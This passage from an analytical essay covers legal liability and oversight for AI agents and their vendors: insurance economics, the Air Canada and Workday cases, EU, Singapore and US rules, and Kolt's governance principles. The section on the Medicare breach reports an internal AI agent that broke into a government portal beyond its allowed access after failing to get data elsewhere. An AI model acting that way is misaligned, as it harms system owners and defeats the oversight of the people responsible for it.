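Kolt sees a difficulty with negligence claims of this kind, because American agency law holds principals liable for carelessness in selecting or supervising an agent only if the harm was foreseeable, and AI agents are often unpredictable. A court could partly resolve this by asking whether the type of harm was foreseeable, rather than the exact event. A company that lets purchasing software act on strangers' documents can expect some of them to contain tricks, even though nobody could have predicted which sentence in a catalogue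 would mislead the software.

Gabison and Xian point out that in a system with several AI agents, nobody has an incentive to improve the subordinate agents if only the coordinating agent attracts liability. If the subordinate agents belong to other companies, the vendor should get indemnities from those companies before promising one to the client.

### Deposits and insurance

The simplest bond is a deposit with a third party, but a vendor would have to lock away $1 million to cover the fault in the example.

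Insurance requires much less cash, but the vendors that most need it have the least reason to buy it. Without insurance, a vendor with assets of $300,000 and no second check would lose an average of 2% of those assets, or $6,000, a year. Full cover would cost at least $20,000. As Shavell explains, seven-tenths of that premium would pay for harm that the vendor would otherwise leave to its victims. So if clients want the vendor to have insurance, they or the law will have to require it.

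Compulsory insurance makes the vendor more careful only if the insurer can see the vendor's precautions. If the insurer can verify the second check, it can halve the premium to $10,000, and the vendor gains by spending $8,000 on the check. If the insurer can't verify it, the premium is the same either way, and the vendor saves $8,000 by skipping the check. Even a vendor with $900,000, which would have bought the check under strict liability without insurance, would now skip it.

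The law could instead require vendors to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such rules may shut out parties with few assets. A $1 million minimum would exclude the vendor with $300,000 even if it would buy the check and full insurance, and so pay the whole expected cost of its risk.

An insurer needs much the same information as a client, including logs, test results and notice of updates. It may make better use of this information because it can compare many vendors and spread the cost of its experts across them. But correlated errors are a problem for insurers too, since one faulty model could lead to claims from hundreds of companies in the same week.

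Insurers have begun both to exclude AI risks and to sell separate cover for them. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI that performs worse than expected.

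A client should read the vendor's insurance policy, not just ask whether it has one. If 50 clients suffer losses from the same fault and split a $1 million limit equally, each gets $20,000. The client's own policies may also have gaps. For example, a policy that covers losses when a fraudster deceives an employee may not cover them when the same trick works on software.

### What courts have made of delegation to AI

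In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that customers could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an early case, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that Air Canada had negligently misled Moffatt and ordered the airline to pay about C$812 in damages, interest and fees.

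The decision does not bind other courts, but it makes economic sense because Air Canada could have corrected the chatbot far more easily than its customers could have checked every answer. The tribunal did not have to decide whether the airline could recover the money from a vendor.

*Mobley v. Workday*, in California, concerns a vendor's liability to people who never chose its software. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability, and that he sent more than 100 applications to companies using it and all of them failed. He sent one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

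Federal anti-discrimination laws bind employers and "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let the case against Workday continue on the theory that employers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the statutes to distinguish delegation to software from delegation to a person. Otherwise, she reasoned, an outside firm that had to obey the law when its staff made decisions could escape it by selling a program that made the same decisions.

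In agency terms, the judge treated the vendor as the agent and the software as the agent's tool. One of the judge's reasons concerned hidden information. Suppose a vendor knows that its software screens out everyone who attended a historically black college, but the employers using it don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so it seems that nobody would be liable for it unless the vendor was.

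An appeal court had earlier refused to hold individual supervisors liable under these laws, partly because an employer that has to pay damages will quickly correct its own staff. Judge Lin thought this reasoning did not extend to Workday, since its customers allegedly did not tightly control its tools.

This ruling was preliminary, so the court had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. Workday denies them. It told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its customers keep full control of hiring and that its technology looks only at qualifications. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

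The current dispute is about whether the applicants can sue as a group. Judge Lin provisionally allowed a group claim for age discrimination in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked to represent several much larger classes. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, their main argument is that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether the design has a discriminatory effect.

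On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse the larger classes, which could include millions of people, and to break up the existing group. In its filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that two different companies built the three features in dispute, that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that it made none of the hiring decisions. The judge will hold a hearing on the larger classes in March, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*, a Reuters report in French. The judge had not ruled on breaking up the existing group when Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) appeared on 12 November.

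The answer could matter as much as the ruling on agents. If Workday succeeds, applicants could still sue one by one, but few people will hire a lawyer over a single rejection they can't explain. A vendor with ample assets can be as hard to deter as a judgment-proof one if hardly anyone sues it. But Workday's point about configuration is serious, because an employer that sets its own criteria may be the party that could most easily have prevented a bad result.

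### The Medicare breach

Employers chose Workday's software, and applicants at least knew they were applying for a job. An incident in Australia, by contrast, harmed a party that had no dealings with the AI agent.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages released in parliament. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

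OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (2026) reports that staff checked this inbox once a day. They saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

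An ordinary client's contract could have included a right to audit, a deadline for reporting incidents and an indemnity. The Australian government had no contract with OpenAI for this work. The government could have secured an old portal better, and it failed to detect the breach itself. But OpenAI could have restricted the AI agent's access, had the records of the agent's actions, and could afford to pay for any damage.

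Prompt notice would have helped more than compensation in this case, because there was little damage and notice would have let the government close the gap before someone malicious found it. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

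A company that has a duty to report a breach may still save money by concealing it. Suppose that reporting a breach costs the company $1 million in claims and lost business, and that a concealed breach has a 10% chance of coming out and costing the same amount. Without a fine, concealment costs an average of $100,000. If the company is fined only when a concealed breach comes out, the fine has to exceed $9 million to make reporting cheaper. If prompt reporting halves the company's costs, the fine has to exceed $4 million.

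Australia seems likely to combine the two. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* says that developers of the most advanced models would have to disclose incidents quickly and allow independent evaluation, and that a new regulator could impose significant penalties. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties.

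The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. Shavell lists criminal liability as a last resort for parties with too few assets for damages to deter them. OpenAI does not lack assets, so the better argument for the offence in its case is that damages for a breach like this one would be tiny.

### Rules that prescribe oversight and contract terms

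Some public rules tell companies how to monitor AI systems or what to put in their contracts, before anything goes wrong.

| Rule | Whom it concerns | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024), rules for high-risk systems | Providers of the systems and the organisations that use them ("deployers") | Human oversight, monitoring and logs |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force for firms since January 2025 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Audit, termination and exit terms in contracts for digital services |
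| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Makers and sellers of products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Strict liability for defects, including defects in software |
| Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) | Any organisation that deploys AI agents | Limits on what agents may do, and named people accountable for them (voluntary) |
| US bank regulators' joint guidance on third-party relationships (June 2023) | Banks | Checks before signing, suitable contract terms and continued monitoring |

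The EU AI Act mainly addresses hidden action. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The Act thus roughly assigns duties to the party best able to prevent the harm. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become subject to the provider's duties.

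The Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. But it does not limit how many decisions one person may oversee, so it leaves deployers to handle much of the problem of speed and tired reviewers. It also covers only listed uses, which include screening job applicants but not paying suppliers' invoices.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so deployers should check which date applies to them.

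The Digital Operational Resilience Act addresses hidden action by requiring certain contract terms. When a digital service supports a critical or important function, the financial firm's contract must give the firm and its regulators rights to inspect and audit the vendor. It must also provide for a transition period, so that the firm can leave without interrupting its work. These requirements also help firms with little bargaining power. A small bank might never persuade a large vendor to accept an audit, but the vendor can't sell such a service to any bank in the EU without agreeing to allow audits.

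An audit right doesn't guarantee that the auditor will understand the model. The Act does require firms to consider whether they depend too heavily on one provider or on closely connected ones, which could reveal that two vendors rent the same model. A bank's payments to customers are likely to count as a critical function, but its stationery invoices probably don't, so the strongest clauses may not cover them.

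The revised Product Liability Directive addresses the victim's lack of information. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. The maker remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates. However, only individuals can claim, and only for harms such as injury, damaged property or lost data. The directive therefore does not compensate a company that paid a forged invoice or an applicant who suffered discrimination.

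Singapore's framework is the only one of the five written specifically for AI agents. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and access before deployment and deciding which actions need a person's approval, so it comes closest to the written delegation of authority that an invoice agent needs. It addresses unclear authority and accountability. But it offers victims no compensation and has no legal force of its own, so its effect depends on whether clients and vendors choose to follow it.

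The US guidance covers both hidden information before a contract and hidden action after it. Banks should investigate a vendor's experience and finances, negotiate audit and termination rights, and keep monitoring the vendor. They remain responsible for the work they outsource, which gives them a reason to do this carefully. However, the guidance is general and does not cover how to test a model that changes every few months.

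### Inclusivity, visibility and liability

Kolt proposes three principles for governing AI agents, and each would fill some of the gaps in these rules.

Inclusivity means that an AI agent should consider other people as well as its user. Agency theorists usually ask whether an agent serves its principal, but a perfectly loyal agent can harm others. An invoice agent could loyally pay every small supplier as late as possible so that the client earns interest on the money. OpenAI's agent in Australia was likewise doing the research it had been assigned.

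Kolt admits that this principle leaves questions open. Two customers of the same company might use its AI agents to bargain with each other, and it isn't obvious whose interests the company should protect. The law already covers some agents who serve several principals, such as trustees who must treat beneficiaries impartially. But it often relies on consent, which is impractical to obtain from millions of users. For outsourced work, a more modest version of the principle seems workable, in which the AI agent serves the client within limits that the law sets to protect others.

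Visibility means that people outside the developer can find out what AI agents do. Kolt discusses proposals for logs, real-time surveillance, and identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved in an activity. An identifier could have helped Australian officials work out whose software had entered their portal. Another proposal is to give outside auditors access to a model's code and training data, which an ordinary client is unlikely to get, even through an audit clause.

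Liability is meant both to compensate victims and to make developers, vendors and users more careful. How well it works depends on visibility into the AI agent's actions, because a victim who can't find out what the agent did will struggle to prove a claim. Shavell showed that it also depends on whether the defendant has enough assets to pay for the harm, so insurance requirements and direct safety rules may be necessary too.

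One objection to strict duties is that they raise costs and so favour large vendors. If an annual audit costs $200,000, a vendor with 1,000 clients pays $200 per client, while one with 20 pays $10,000. Small vendors may leave the market. Clients would then depend on fewer vendors and perhaps fewer models, which would make correlated errors worse.

Kolt worries that a high standard of care could discourage large developers from building specialised AI agents. Agency law sets a higher standard for agents with special skills, so a specialised AI agent might face a higher standard than a general-purpose one. Companies such as OpenAI and Google might then leave the work to smaller firms that do it less safely.

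Either effect could dominate, probably depending on the form of the duty. A fixed cost, such as a compulsory audit, is hardest on small vendors, while exposure to damages matters most to companies with assets to lose. Regulators can reduce the first problem by letting clients share the work of checking a common vendor, as the US guidance already allows banks to do. They can reduce the second by applying the same standard to general-purpose and specialised AI agents when a vendor sells both for the same job.
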